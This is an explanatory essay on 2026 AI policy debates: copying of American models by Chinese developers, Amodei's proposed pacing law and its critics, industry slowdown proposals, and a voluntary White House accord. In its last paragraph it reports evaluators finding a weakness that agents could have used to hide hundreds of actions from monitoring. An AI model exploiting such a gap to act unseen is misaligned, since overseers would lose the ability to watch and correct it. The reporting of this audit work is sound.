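Following American developers seems to be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the useful data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If this lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. The protections work less well for programming, because anyone using a model to write software can see the code and the steps it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden.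 Of the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed in February to Chinese copiers, some 13 million came from one company that was mainly collecting programming work.

ChinaTalk's estimate supports a slowdown by the whole American industry much better than one by a single company. If Anthropic alone waits, Chinese developers can still follow OpenAI and Google. A law that made all three wait would give Chinese developers less to follow. The United States could try this without first reaching an agreement with China, but it would have only months to spare.

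### Who wants whom to slow down

Amodei's case for staying in the race is what he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

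He no longer thinks setting an example is enough. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. It would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

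thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. Anthropic is racing towards very powerful AI in order to set an example, so its rivals have to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. That is a poor bargain if the safety practices aren't good enough, and thezvi thinks they are far from it. The objection is strongest on Amodei's own terms, since he concedes that a company in second place can also set an example.

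Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want companies to keep competing but agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted words the same way.

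In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI had already suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Three years later, the company complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. This is a stag hunt, in which each developer would hold back if it were confident enough that the others would too. But Tech Trenches notes that the new proposal has no numerical limit, no timetable and nobody to enforce it.

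The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slower progress. If he is right, even a 14-month lead is far too short, and ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't remove the need for an agreement.

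Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

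They could be sincere and still benefit. A company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a newcomer can. Tech Trenches also points to a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress before Amodei's essay. Under the draft, the government could have asked a judge to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic later said it would change that part. The law Amodei describes in public is considerably stricter and would slow Anthropic too, which is some evidence against Sacks's explanation.

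#### The White House accord

The one agreement the American companies have signed does little to settle these disputes. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that slows down still has no assurance that the others will. Chinese developers are not part of it.

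Outside inspection could still make restraint less risky if it let developers check that their rivals had paused. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not confirmed this by late October. According to thezvi, evaluators don't yet have the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.
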